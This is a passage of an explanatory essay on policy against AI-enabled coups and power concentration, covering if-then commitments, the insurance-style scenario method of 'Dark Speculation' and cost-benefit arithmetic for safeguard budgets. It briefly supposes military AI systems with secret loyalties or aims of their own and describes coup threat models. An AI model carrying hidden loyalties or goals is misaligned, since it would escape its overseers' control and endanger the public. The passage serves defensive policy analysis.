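Warning indicators let people postpone part of that choice. The writer Holden Karnofsky has proposed "if-then commitments", under which a company shuts down a model that shows a dangerous capability. A version for power concentration could require outside approval if one person became able to direct a large part of a country's military AI. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on how likely it is to apply. The rule works only if outsiders can tell when someone has reached the threshold, which is a serious weakness against plotters who control that information.

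Governments can also look for policies that work well in very different futures. Buying military AI from several suppliers, for example, also protects against ordinary technical faults, and audits for secret loyalties might detect an AI system with aims of its own. These policies could be worthwhile even if the risk of a coup turned out to be low. Centralising all advanced AI under one authority is much riskier, because its effect depends on who controls that authority.

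All these approaches need a list of possible futures, and the list may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central problem in estimating the risks of advanced AI, since analysts can't put a probability on an event that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes a repeated process in which one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results.

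The proposal is modelled on an American programme that requires insurers to assess imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the affected neighbourhoods, and insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

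Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at an average rate, and each causes a loss of uncertain size. If N events happen within a period, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

When the frequency and severity of events are independent, the average annual loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose underwriters estimated that a coup through secretly loyal military AI had a 0.1% annual rate and would cost $20 trillion, and that a coup by a president with a loyal robot army had a 0.2% annual rate and would cost $50 trillion. The average losses would be $20 billion and $100 billion a year. Yet neither coup would happen in 97% of decades, so a government that relied on experience would probably conclude that it had nothing to prepare for.

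Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This would help when estimating the risk of power concentration, because people who have just invented a vivid coup scenario may find it too easy to believe. The required detail can also expose steps that don't work, so the process could lower estimates as well as raise them. They support the process with a mathematical model rather than a trial.

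The insurance model fits some harms better than others. Underwriters have experience valuing destroyed buildings, but there is no market price for the loss of a vote. The basic model also assumes that events can recur at the same rate, whereas a permanent seizure of power could happen only once. Scenarios that include detailed plans for a coup might also help someone carry one out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, includes a section on managing such "information hazards", and the scenario writers would need similar rules about what to publish.

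### How much should a government spend?

Suppose an AI-enabled coup in the United States would cost $50 trillion, or ten years of lost output at the earlier figure of $5 trillion a year. A package of safeguards would prevent one in ten such coups over the next 30 years. If p is the chance of a coup without the package, the package is worth:

p × 0.1 × $50 trillion

The package is worth $500 billion if p is 10% and $50 billion if p is 1%. In either case, the government should buy it if it costs $5 billion and refuse it if it costs $1 trillion. The tenfold uncertainty matters only for prices between $50 billion and $500 billion. At $200 billion, the package breaks even when p is 4%, so officials only have to judge whether p is above or below 4%.

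Uncertainty about how well the safeguards work matters just as much. If they would prevent only one coup in a hundred, even the $5 billion package would be worth its cost only if the risk of a coup were at least 1%.

Now suppose the government can choose any budget. The first $10 billion would halve the risk, and each further dollar would achieve less:

remaining risk = p × 10 / (10 + S)

S is spending, in billions of dollars. The budget that minimises spending plus expected harm is $61 billion if p is 1% and $214 billion if p is 10%, so a tenfold increase in risk raises the best budget only 3.5-fold. For each budget, the table shows how far spending plus expected harm would exceed the minimum for the true risk.

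| Budget | Extra cost if the risk is 1% | Extra cost if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $61 billion | None | $331 billion |
| $137 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| $214 billion | $105 billion | None |

In this example, underestimating the risk costs about three times as much as overestimating it. The middle budget limits the cost of a mistake in either direction to $40 billion, and the government can choose it without deciding which probability is right. The government still has to decide how low the risk might plausibly be, because at 0.01% the best budget would be zero.

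Errors can do more damage when a safeguard against one coup makes another more likely. Suppose a government takeover of all advanced AI would eliminate a 4% risk of a coup by a company but double a 3% risk of a coup by the president. The total would fall from 7% to 6%. If both original risks were ten times smaller, the takeover would still reduce the total, from 0.7% to 0.6%. If only the company risk were ten times smaller, the takeover would raise the total from 3.4% to 6%.
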